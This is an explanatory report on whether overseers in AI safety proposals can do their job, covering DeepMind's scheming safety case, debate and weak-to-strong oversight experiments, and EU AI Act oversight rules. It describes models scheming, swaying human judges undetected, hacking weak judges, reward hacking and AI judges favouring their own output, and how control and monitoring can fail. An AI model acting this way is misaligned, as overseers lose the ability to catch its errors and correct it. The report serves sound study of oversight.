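# The assumption of a competent overseer in AI safety proposals

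## What do AI safety proposals ask of an overseer?

Most proposals for making artificial intelligence safe rely on an overseer, a person or organization that checks an AI system, or the company that built it, and acts on what it finds. The overseer may be a person who grades a model's answers during training, an outside audit firm, an employee who can overrule an automated decision, or a government office that receives reports of accidents. Even if a proposal's technique is sound, the proposal can fail because the overseer lacks staff or skill, serves the company it is supposed to check, or does not exist.

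A safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 shows how heavily a safety argument can depend on the overseer. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro, as used inside the company, could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It argued that a misaligned model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to do severe harm, and tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short. DeepMind based the stealth requirement on an analogy with its staff, reasoning that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model under comparable oversight would need comparable skill.

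Six outside reviewers criticized the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They called the assumption about oversight "load-bearing" and found its human baseline "asserted, not demonstrated". DeepMind's paper did not establish three things that the analogy between AI agents and employees requires: that ordinary oversight has in fact prevented severe harm by insiders, that companies watch AI agents at least as closely as they watch employees, and that AI agents resemble employees in the respects that matter for oversight.

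The reviewers' objections are mostly about the human overseers. The safety case did not specify who reviews what, who can approve an action, how fast anyone could intervene or how a shutdown would work. Companies have economic reasons to watch AI less closely than they watch employees, and people relax their scrutiny as trust grows. AI agents act faster than employees and produce more than anyone can realistically read, and many copies of one model can make the same mistake at once. Overseers also suffer from alert fatigue, time pressure and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed human decisions 35 to 56 percent of the time without detection.

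Barrett and colleagues also cite two accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Because neither was deliberate, they do not show that a saboteur would get past ordinary controls, and Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the financial threshold for severe harm. Still, the CrowdStrike crash alone casts doubt on the claim that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, since it came from a single accepted change and involved no stealth.

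None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers could not tell whether the safety case had informed a deployment decision or was exploratory research. They attributed its gaps to the state of the whole field, and DeepMind had already listed several of the objections. The unproved part of the safety case was a claim about people and their working conditions, and most other safety proposals include a similar claim.

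### Four proposals and their overseers

Scalable oversight is a family of methods meant to let a weaker judge reliably supervise a more capable AI system. The overseer is a human judge or a smaller model standing in for one. The system gives an answer that the judge could not check unaided, and the same system or another one provides help, such as a critique, a breakdown into smaller questions, or a case for the opposite answer. The judge reads this material and picks the better answer, and developers use the verdict to train the system or to accept or reject its output. The help makes the judge's work easier, but the judge must still distinguish sound arguments from merely persuasive ones. In the theoretical paper *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) cautiously summarizes the technical results as showing that weaker supervisors can partly oversee stronger models.

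In a third-party audit, the overseer is a body outside both the developer and the state. It must get access to the system and the company's records, choose a standard, test against it, and report to someone who can act. In the DeepMind review, for example, six people worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months, to produce a single round of comments. They had little contact with the company and saw no log of hazards and no description of the system's boundaries. The overseer's skill matters as much as its access. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a late-2023 Stanford essay by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, refers to research in which health inspectors who observed identical conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time about whether to cite a major violation.

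A human-in-the-loop mandate is a legal or organisational rule that a person must review an AI system's output or be able to override it. The overseer, usually an employee of the organisation that uses the system, has to follow what the system is doing, notice when an output is wrong, know what an intervention would change, and then intervene. How much power the overseer needs depends on the setting. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a factory robot may need a stop button, while staff using a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report problems to the provider. It also warns of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or objections that the workplace ignores by default.

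Under incident reporting, a developer or user tells a designated body when an AI system has caused serious harm or come close to it. Guha and colleagues favour incident reporting because companies learn of new risks first and government had no good way to identify, verify or act on them. The overseer depends on somebody at the company to notice the event, recognise it as reportable and send it in. The receiving agency must then read the report, establish the cause, compare it with other reports, and warn others or order a change. A duty to report does not by itself enable the agency to warn others or order changes. California's SB 53 created the first mandatory incident reports for frontier models, the most capable ones, but it covers reporting and not authority over deployment, as Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*.

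### Five requirements and three kinds of failure

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they derive four conditions for a person to do it effectively. Someone can reliably avert a risk only if they have an action available that would avert it (causal power), can carry it through (self-control), know the risk is coming and which action would help (epistemic access), and want to help (fitting intentions). A person who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles may have the means to intervene, the knowledge and the goodwill, and still fail because the job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander.

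Their account is about one person at one system. Stretched to cover firms and agencies, it yields five requirements:

- Information: access to the facts about the system, its use and its effects.
- Competence: the skill to interpret those facts and choose a response.
- Time: enough hours, staff and attention for the number of cases.
- Independence: freedom from reliance on the party under oversight for pay, career or continued access.
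- Authority: the power to compel a change, or a dependable route to someone who has it.

This report splits epistemic access into information and competence because they have different remedies. A company can provide information by opening its records, but competence takes hiring and training. Independence corresponds only loosely to fitting intentions, since an auditor paid by the client may be scrupulous and an independent one may be lazy. Still, institutions can arrange independence, but they can't directly arrange goodwill. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to interfaces, acknowledges that designers may also be unable to prevent people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly.

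| Proposal | Information | Competence | Time | Independence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Arguments and evidence the judge can check | Telling sound arguments from persuasive ones | Enough to read the material for each answer | No stake in the system passing | The verdict changes training or blocks the output |
| Third-party audit | System, data and company records | Technical skill and a clear standard | Months of expert work | No reliance on the client's goodwill | A regulator or buyer acts on the findings |
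| Human in the loop | The system's state and the effects of intervening | Knowledge of the field and of the system's limits | Minutes and attention for each case | Freedom to disagree with the employer's tool | A working override |
| Incident reporting | Complete, comparable reports | Ability to trace causes | Staff to read and follow up | No reliance on the companies that report | Power to order a fix |

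How an overseer fails depends on which requirement it doesn't meet. A thin overseer is well-meaning but lacks information, competence or time. In late 2023, Guha and colleagues judged that the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency with long experience of investigating companies, lacked the technical and institutional capacity to run a full AI auditing programme. Fewer than one percent of new AI PhDs were going to work in government at the time. A captured overseer is able to act but serves the interests of those it oversees, like an audit firm that softens its findings to keep a client. More money may not fix this problem, though it does help a thin overseer.

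An overseer is absent when no body has both the task of oversight and the legal power to perform it, even if capable staff are in place. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but by Rost's account it could not, as of early 2026, compel disclosure, require changes before deployment or block a release it thought unsafe. The US Food and Drug Administration, by contrast, can recall a medical device that contains AI or withdraw its authorisation. The DeepMind reviewers lacked such powers too, and had less access than the Institute. They could publish their criticism, but no one had to respond to it.

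### Why modest shortfalls add up

Suppose an overseer has an 80 percent chance of meeting each of the five requirements, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all five is then 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of meeting all five, it would need about a 96 percent chance of meeting each one.

The reasoning comes from the study of public programmes. In *Implementation*, Pressman and Wildavsky (1984) examined a federal development programme in Oakland with a model that multiplied the probabilities of many separate approvals, which made success look very unlikely. Alexander (1989) replied in *Improbable Implementation* that the result depended on the model's assumptions and that its probabilities had no empirical basis. The 0.8 used here is also an assumption that nobody has measured. The example shows only that an overseer can look adequate on each requirement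 considered separately and still usually fail at least one.

The assumption that the requirements are independent is the weaker one. Without it, the same five probabilities are compatible with any chance of a complete overseer from zero to 80 percent. The chance is zero if each requirement fails in a different fifth of cases, and it rises to 80 percent if all five fail in the same fifth.

The same budget pays for an overseer's skill and time, so an overseer tends to have both or neither. Legal power also brings information. Without it, the British institute sees only the models that companies choose to show it, and they can withdraw access at any time. But independence and competence often conflict. According to Guha and colleagues, government auditors would be independent of the company they audit but too few for the work, while private firms could supply the staff but would struggle to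 stay independent.

Dependence also matters when a second overseer backs up the first. If two overseers each have an independent 33 percent chance of being complete, there is a 55 percent chance that at least one is. If both rely on the same scarce experts or company documents, they may fail together, and the second adds little. In a related theoretical argument about a prospective superintelligence, Rost says that checks which operate separately when the gap in ability between overseer and system is modest begin to degrade together when it is very large, because they all need someone who can follow what the system is doing. A milder form of this overlap already exists wherever several safeguards depend on the same few people.

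### How hidden is the assumption?

*AI Governance at the Frontier*, by Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines what would have to be true for five American proposals from 2023 and 2024 to work. The proposals were a policy statement by OpenAI, a plan from three civil society groups, an academic paper, California's vetoed bill SB-1047 and a framework by four US senators. Four of the five needed a government with the talent and capacity for technical tasks such as setting standards. Four needed an existing audit industry with the capacity and access to examine AI systems. Three needed frameworks for incident reporting, which, according to the paper, were neither standardised nor widely used.

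Five proposals are a small sample, and the researchers inferred most of these assumptions. They could not tell whether the writers believed the capacity already existed or expected it to come later. A plan for a future regulator is reasonable if it explains how the regulator will come to exist, but the proposals seldom gave the order in which things should happen. Narayanan and colleagues also observe that the belief that government should do most of the overseeing depends on government having the resources to do it, and that several proposals rely on the same auditors and outside experts, who could be overloaded.

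The assumption is sometimes explicit, but stating it does not ensure that it holds. The academic paper among the five lists adequate resources and time for auditors as a precondition. DeepMind's list of doubts includes the possibility that companies would trust AI more than people and, for economic reasons, monitor it less. The European Union's AI Act calls for competent human overseers and adequately resourced authorities, and leaves it to employers and member states to provide them.

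Guha and colleagues treat the matter as one of institutional feasibility, meaning the executive branch's capacity to develop and carry out a rule. Their evidence suggests that even undemanding rules need a working overseer. A 2020 executive order told US federal agencies to publish lists of their own uses of AI. At most half of the agencies with demonstrable uses did so, and Customs and Border Protection declined to count its facial scanning as AI. An earlier inventory had taken a team of about 30 Stanford students more than a year. Similarly, after the government cut back its random checks of food labels, federal auditors concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry.

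Nuclear safety offers a stronger model. States that join the Convention on Nuclear Safety commit to giving their regulator adequate authority, competence, money and staff, and to separating it from bodies that promote nuclear energy. These commitments come close to the five requirements above. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), these states must also report on how they are meeting their obligations and answer questions about the report at regular review meetings. The reviews do not provide more inspectors, but a government with an understaffed regulator has to explain itself to other governments.

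## How capable must the judge be for scalable oversight to work?

In scalable oversight, the judge's competence is the assumption most in doubt, because the judge is by design less capable than the system it judges. Supporters of scalable oversight do not claim that any judge is good enough. Each method relies on the judge having a particular skill, and several experiments have measured how often human and AI judges have it.

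### Three methods and what they ask of the judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two copies of a capable model defend opposite answers to a question for a fixed number of rounds, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the transcript and picks a winner. Training rewards the winning side, so the model should learn to argue in whatever way wins. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie. The defence of a false answer needs a false step, and an opponent as capable as the liar can point to it, so the judge only has to settle that step.

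Scalable oversight works only if true answers are easier to defend to the particular judge than false ones. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe this condition as truthful arguments having "a systematic advantage in persuading the judge". If the judge can't follow the disputed step, or is swayed by a confident tone, training rewards persuasion instead of truth. Researchers call it judge hacking when a model learns to exploit its judge's errors. The researchers who proposed debate left open whether people would understand the debates well enough.

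In consultancy, a single model, the consultant, argues for one answer to a judge, who questions it and then decides. The judge has to find any flaw in the argument without an opponent to point it out. Experimenters usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees scores 50 percent. In a variant called open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it prefers, so a judge who always agrees is right exactly as often as the model is. This variant is closer to how people use AI systems. Researchers mostly treat consultancy as a baseline for better methods to beat.

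In weak-to-strong supervision, a weak supervisor labels a set of examples instead of judging arguments. Developers train a stronger model on those labels, then test it on questions whose answers they know. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) showed that the stronger model can outperform its supervisor. *DC-W2S* (2026) explains that the stronger model draws on its own better internal representations. It may already have the relevant concept, in which case rough labels are enough to identify it.

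This method can therefore work even if the judge makes many mistakes, as long as the student doesn't learn to copy them. *Trust Functions* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that students trained on weak labels still perform worse than models trained on true ones, and that confidently wrong labels can make training fail entirely when the data shift. The difference in performance can't be measured in the cases that matter most for safety, because nobody has the true labels.

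### How the odds change with the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on the overseer's chances. They modelled oversight as a game between a Guard, the trusted overseer, and a Houdini, a typically stronger model that tries to defeat the oversight. Fourteen language models took part, the weakest being Llama 3.2 3B and the strongest a version of GPT-4o from early 2025. The researchers recorded how often each model won in each role against the others, and from these results they gave every model two ratings on the Elo scale familiar from chess, one as Guard and one as Houdini. The Guard's chance of winning is

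p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G is the Guard's rating and E_H is the Houdini's. Equal ratings give 50 percent. If the Houdini is 200 points ahead, the Guard wins about 24 percent of games. At 400 points the exponent is 1, so p = 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11, or about 9 percent, and at 800 points it is about 1 percent.

Those ratings measure skill at one game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which of two answers people prefer. They proposed that skill at a game changes with general ability in three phases. Below some minimum, the player is incompetent at the game and extra ability makes no difference, just as the average toddler loses every game of chess. Above the minimum, skill rises linearly with ability. Finally it levels off, because two perfect players of tic-tac-toe will always draw however clever they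 are. The researchers found roughly this pattern in a simple counting game that has a known best strategy.

A judge on the lower plateau, far below the threshold at which oversight starts to improve, gains nothing from a little more training or a slightly better tool. An institution that spends its budget on such small upgrades may see no improvement until the judge crosses that threshold.

Nested oversight is one proposal for handling a wide capability gap between the judge and the target model. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the target. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

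Suppose that game skill rises point for point with general ability, and that the target is 400 points more capable than the first overseer. If a Guard and a Houdini of equal general ability are evenly matched, a single stage succeeds 9 percent of the time. Splitting the gap into two stages of 200 points gives each stage a 24 percent chance of success but only a 6 percent chance that both succeed, so nesting lowers the overall chance of success. If the game instead gives the Guard a 400-point advantage at equal ability, a single stage succeeds 50 percent of the time, while two stages succeed 76 percent of the time each and 58 percent together. Nesting helps in the second case because the game already favours the overseer. Engels and colleagues found the same pattern in their numerical results, where a single stage appeared to be best when the Houdini had the advantage at equal ability.

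"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates that when the target is 400 Elo points ahead of the overseer in general ability, nested oversight succeeds 51.7 percent of the time in Debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent in Wargames. These estimates can differ from the 9 percent chance of winning that the Elo formula gives a player who is 400 points behind, because a 400-point gap in general ability can translate into a larger or smaller gap in skill at a particular game.

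Oversight's success rate of 51.7 percent in Debate is almost four times its 13.5 percent in Mafia, mostly because the games have different rules. The judge in Debate chooses between two answers, so tossing a coin would win half the time, and 51.7 percent is barely better. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer among them who eliminates one player each night. Villagers who act at random almost never win, so the baseline for the 13.5 percent is near zero. A developer who reads the Debate figure as "oversight works half the time" would be relying on a judge who contributes almost nothing.

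Engels and colleagues found an encouraging trend in Debate. On most of the question sets they used, judges improved with general ability while debaters did not become better at misleading them. But the questions stayed equally hard, and Recchia and colleagues point out that the more capable judges may have known more of the answers. The estimates at 400 points are also extrapolations, since the 14 models covered a range of only 274 points on Chatbot Arena and the researchers assumed that the fitted lines continue beyond it. They also prompted the models to act deceptively, which is easier than training a model to deceive, but prompted deception may also be easier to defeat.

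### People who know that the model is usually right

Recchia and colleagues ran two studies with human judges, who knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". This matters because real evaluators usually know the model's answer and roughly how accurate it has been. Both studies used questions with two possible answers, on surgery or medicine, contract law, evidence law, and Lojban, an invented language that very few people know.

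The first study had 192 participants, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person answered four questions alone, discussed them with a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and then answered again. The model had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly beforehand. Half of the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers, a kind of one-round debate.

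Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from roughly 55 percent to 71 percent, but they would have scored 75 percent by copying its answers. Reading both arguments produced no significant overall gain, although an exploratory analysis found that it helped when the model was wrong. Reading them also made people's probability estimates less accurate on average. The group without the arguments mostly deferred to the model, which was a decent strategy because the model was right three times in four.

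A little arithmetic shows how good a judge has to be to improve on deference. Let a be the model's accuracy on two-choice questions, r the share of its wrong answers that the judge rejects, and f the share of its right answers that the judge also rejects. Together they are right with probability

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)r

The resulting accuracy is higher than the model's own accuracy, a, only if r/f is greater than a/(1 − a), where r is the rate at which the judge rejects wrong answers and f is the rate at which it rejects right ones. If the model is right 75 percent of the time, the judge must reject wrong answers at more than three times the rate of right ones. The ratio must exceed 19 when the model is right 95 percent of the time, and 99 when it is right 99 percent of the time. So as the model improves, a judge whose rejection rates stay the same goes from being useful to doing harm, at least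 by this measure.

The participants did not reach the ratio of three. They answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where GPT-3.5's initial answer was wrong, or 37.5 percent. Their overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about 18 percent of its right answers, a ratio of roughly two to one. This slightly overstates their skill, since in 20 of the 72 cases the model itself switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning, or did both. Looking for contradictions would probably not work on a model that lies consistently.

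Accuracy gives equal weight to false alarms and missed dangerous outputs, but a safety team might not. It may be sensible to accept many false alarms to stop one dangerous output. Someone then has to investigate those false alarms, so a less skilled judge creates more work for people whose time may be short.

Participants in the second study had much better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK, gave each of them 48 questions over several weeks, and paid $17.50 per question. For each question, participants saw an answer written by a 2023 version of GPT-4, which was again right 75 percent of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. One group also received research questions that GPT-4 had generated to help them test its answer.

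The group with the list scored 73 percent and the group without it 74 percent, a difference chance could easily explain. Specialists who reviewed the generated questions thought only about 40 percent were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Ten other people who did the research without any AI help also scored 73 percent.

After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Most claims in a long answer are true even when its conclusion is false, and participants may have counted each claim they confirmed as support for the conclusion. This is confirmation bias, which is closely related to the automation bias that affects people who supervise AI at work. It persisted among participants who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer.

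Some earlier results were more hopeful. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked to a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on the factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. That suggests a simple strategy of answering when you know and otherwise taking the model's word. The strategy works when people know things the model doesn't, so its advantage shrinks as models learn more. It does not explain the gains Bowman and colleagues found in reading comprehension, where people may have contributed a different skill.

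Both studies tested simple aids with models that are several generations old, so a better protocol might still help. The benefit the first study found on wrong answers is a reason to look at debate itself.

### Debate with weak judges in 2026

Three sets of experiments published in 2026 used newer models and show in more detail when a weak judge gains from debate. The most favourable results for human judges come from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 non-experts across five experiments and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate obscure scientific and technological topics, with three short speeches each. Before and after each debate, judges picked the statement they believed.

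Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after debate but did not improve after consultancy, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Judges in the debate experiment started below 50 percent partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the general topic. Debate was therefore correcting misinformed judges, as a good oversight method should. Still, more than four judges in ten chose the false statement after hearing a capable model explain why it was false. Weighted voting among several human judges did better, at 65.3 percent.

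The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to about 79 percent, a drop that was not statistically significant. None of the methods for combining AI judges raised accuracy significantly. In panels of similar judges, correct minorities yielded to the majority more often than incorrect ones, while the reverse was true in diverse panels.

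In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated what determines whether an AI judge benefits from debate. In their version, one model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees and gives reasons, and a weaker judge rules on whether the solution is correct. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles for which a computer could establish the right verdict.

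In tests of five pairs of models, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three pairs and had no effect in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The judge's general ability did not explain the difference. Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objection instead of merely summarising it. With gpt-oss-20B as judge, the share of correct verdicts that rested on the judge's own checking fell from 67–82 percent without a critic to 16–31 percent with one.

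Elasky and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a single independent critique is nearly as good as a full debate and takes less compute. A developer can also measure both conditions before relying on a judge. However, they tested only five pairs of models on tasks with checkable answers, and they state that they have not shown that their results carry over to vaguer questions, where debate is supposed to be most useful.

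When the judge is very weak, debate between two models can lead to worse judgments than having them argue separately. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 620 expert-level questions on which two capable models disagreed and one of them was right. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, which answered about 20 percent of the questions correctly on their own. They were right 49.2 percent of the time after a debate and 57.0 percent after reading independent arguments from the two models. They did best, at 62.1 percent, after a procedure in which the two models look for the exact point on which they differ and may change their answers.

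That last procedure works because the judge has almost nothing to do. The two models agreed in at least 96 percent of cases, and the judge nearly always accepted the agreed answer. Always trusting the better model in each pair would have scored 64.6 percent, slightly more than any of the procedures, but an overseer would have to know which model was better. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models argue honestly. Two dishonest models could agree on a falsehood, and this judge would approve it. The procedure's advantage over debate disappeared with stronger judges, probably because they could follow the arguments themselves.

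These experiments measure a judge's verdicts, but training a model on such verdicts may have different effects. Carro and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which training against a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to hack the judge. They also cite a study in which debate training led to less reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) than ordinary AI feedback did. So training with an imperfect judge can improve a model even if the model can still exploit the judge's flaws.

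The results don't support a single minimum level of capability. A judge must be able to check the particular point in dispute and must actually check it. Some capable models fail to do this, although people with no expertise sometimes manage it.

### When checking needs little skill

Mathematics is the clearest case in which a weak overseer can safely check a much stronger system. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model, Claude, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A person reading one line a second without a break would need more than six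 months to finish it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the following day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed the result with further computer checks (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

A component of Lean called the kernel checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. This takes no mathematical insight, and the check doesn't depend on how persuasive the proof is or how intelligent its author is. In the terms of Engels and colleagues, the game favours the Guard so heavily that the capability gap is irrelevant.

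When a proof checker is used, people must still judge whether the formal statement is the right one. The checker can confirm that a proof establishes the statement, but it can't determine whether that statement is what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. If a definition left out some relevant cases, a flawless proof could establish only an easier theorem. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) mention this possible mismatch between a formal theorem and the original claim in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, published a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Comparing a short statement and its definitions with the textbook version takes an expert, but it is far less work than following the proof. It also helps if the statement was written before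 the proof existed, by people with no stake in it.

Zhang and colleagues work out when a person can play a similar role without a proof checker. Their example is a conference organiser checking whether a schedule has any conflicts. If the schedule must meet 100 requirements and violates one, checking a requirement at random will expose the violation at least one time in a hundred, however the AI defends the schedule. Each check is easy, and repeated checks build up evidence.

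Small checks reduce the skill a judge needs, but they take time, require steady attention and make the verdict less reliable. Under their rules a single failed check means rejection, so every extra check is another chance to reject a sound schedule by mistake. An organiser who checks all 100 requirements, with a 1 percent chance of wrongly failing each one, will reject a perfect schedule 63 percent of the time.

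Most safety questions have no such checker because nobody can write down the statement to prove. Zhang and colleagues restrict their method to claims with a definite truth value that some procedure could in principle settle, such as whether a schedule has a conflict. The method therefore doesn't cover whether a model will deceive its users over the next year, since deception has no agreed formal definition and the answer depends on situations that no one has listed. A developer could prove a theorem about a simplified substitute, but the difficulty would then lie in judging whether the substitute captures the real danger.

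Some properties of a safety system can be stated precisely enough to prove. Amazon Web Services uses Lean, a proof assistant, to prove security properties of Cedar, its language for writing access rules. Engineers prove the properties for a model of the software, then run tests on both the model and the real code to check that they behave the same way. Similar proofs could show that an AI agent's permissions keep it out of a payroll database, but not what the agent will do with the access it has.

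### Thin, captured and absent judges

The participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' studies had no reason to favour the model, but they lacked expertise, and in the first study they spent a median of only seven minutes on each question. The second study relaxed the time limit and added internet access, but the judges still did no better than the model. Choosing judges well might matter more than equipping them. Of the ten people who worked without AI help, two scored about 90 and 88 percent, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, though two others scored 50 and 58 percent. The researchers trained GPT-4o on the top two's research records and got no improvement over asking the model directly, so what those two did well was not easy to copy.

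A skilled judge can also lack independence. Developers generally choose and pay the people who evaluate their models. Recchia and colleagues describe an evaluator who must decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned, meaning that it shares its developers' intended goals. The evaluator knows that the model is usually right and that the institution would prefer good news, and both make the evaluator more inclined to believe the model before any debate begins. Their experiments tested only the first influence, as no participant had an employer with a product to release.

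Replacing the person with an AI judge saves the salary but may not remove the bias. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that the group grades these tasks by the standards it applies to its staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard on any task, and that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. Zhang and colleagues also note earlier evidence that AI judges favour their own text.

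Such a judge errs in favour of the kind of system it is supposed to check, which has the same practical effect as regulatory capture, even though no one has bribed it. The risk is probably greatest when the judge and the model it judges are closely related. In all five pairs that Elasky and colleagues tested, both models came from the same developer, as they would if a company used an older model to supervise a newer one. The study did not measure whether having a shared developer made the judges more lenient. Regulators who adopt AI tools for their own checks would need to ask the same question.

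Debate, consultancy and weak-to-strong supervision provide no oversight unless whoever trains the model chooses to use them. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, other people can retrain it on their own computers. OpenAI released gpt-oss under a licence that lets anyone modify it, and several of the other models in the 2026 experiments can also be downloaded. Someone who retrains such a model to remove its safeguards has no reason to appoint a judge, and the original developer cannot make them do so. A better debate protocol or a more skilled judge therefore makes no difference to that model.

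## Do people assigned to supervise an AI system catch its errors?

The judges in debate experiments had one question to answer and no other tasks. Most people who supervise AI systems at work have other tasks and a queue of cases, like a recruiter reading a ranked list of applicants or a programmer whose AI agent requests permission to run another command. Laws that require human review are based on the assumption that such people will notice when the system is wrong and act on it. Researchers have tested this assumption many times and found that it holds in some conditions but fails badly in others.

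### What the EU's AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed rules for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit, according to the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*. The Act divides the work of oversight between the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific rules, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

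Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and bring the system to a safe stop. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law may waive this for police and border control.

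The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign the job of supervising the system to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If the deployer has reason to think that normal use of the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities.

Of the five requirements, the two articles cover information, competence and authority. They don't mention time, unless "support" includes it, and they don't require independence. The overseer will usually be the deployer's own employee, and Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. A bank could appoint a trained loan officer with full power to overrule the credit score, then give that officer two minutes per application. A regulator or a court would have to decide whether this counts as effective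 oversight.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and that a duty to make people aware of the bias will be hard to enforce. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but it can't control how many cases the deployer expects an employee to finish in a day.

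As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force six days earlier postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products such as medical devices. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and so includes both articles. The amendment also weakened a separate duty to train staff, so providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

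### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and he thinks such policies can do harm.

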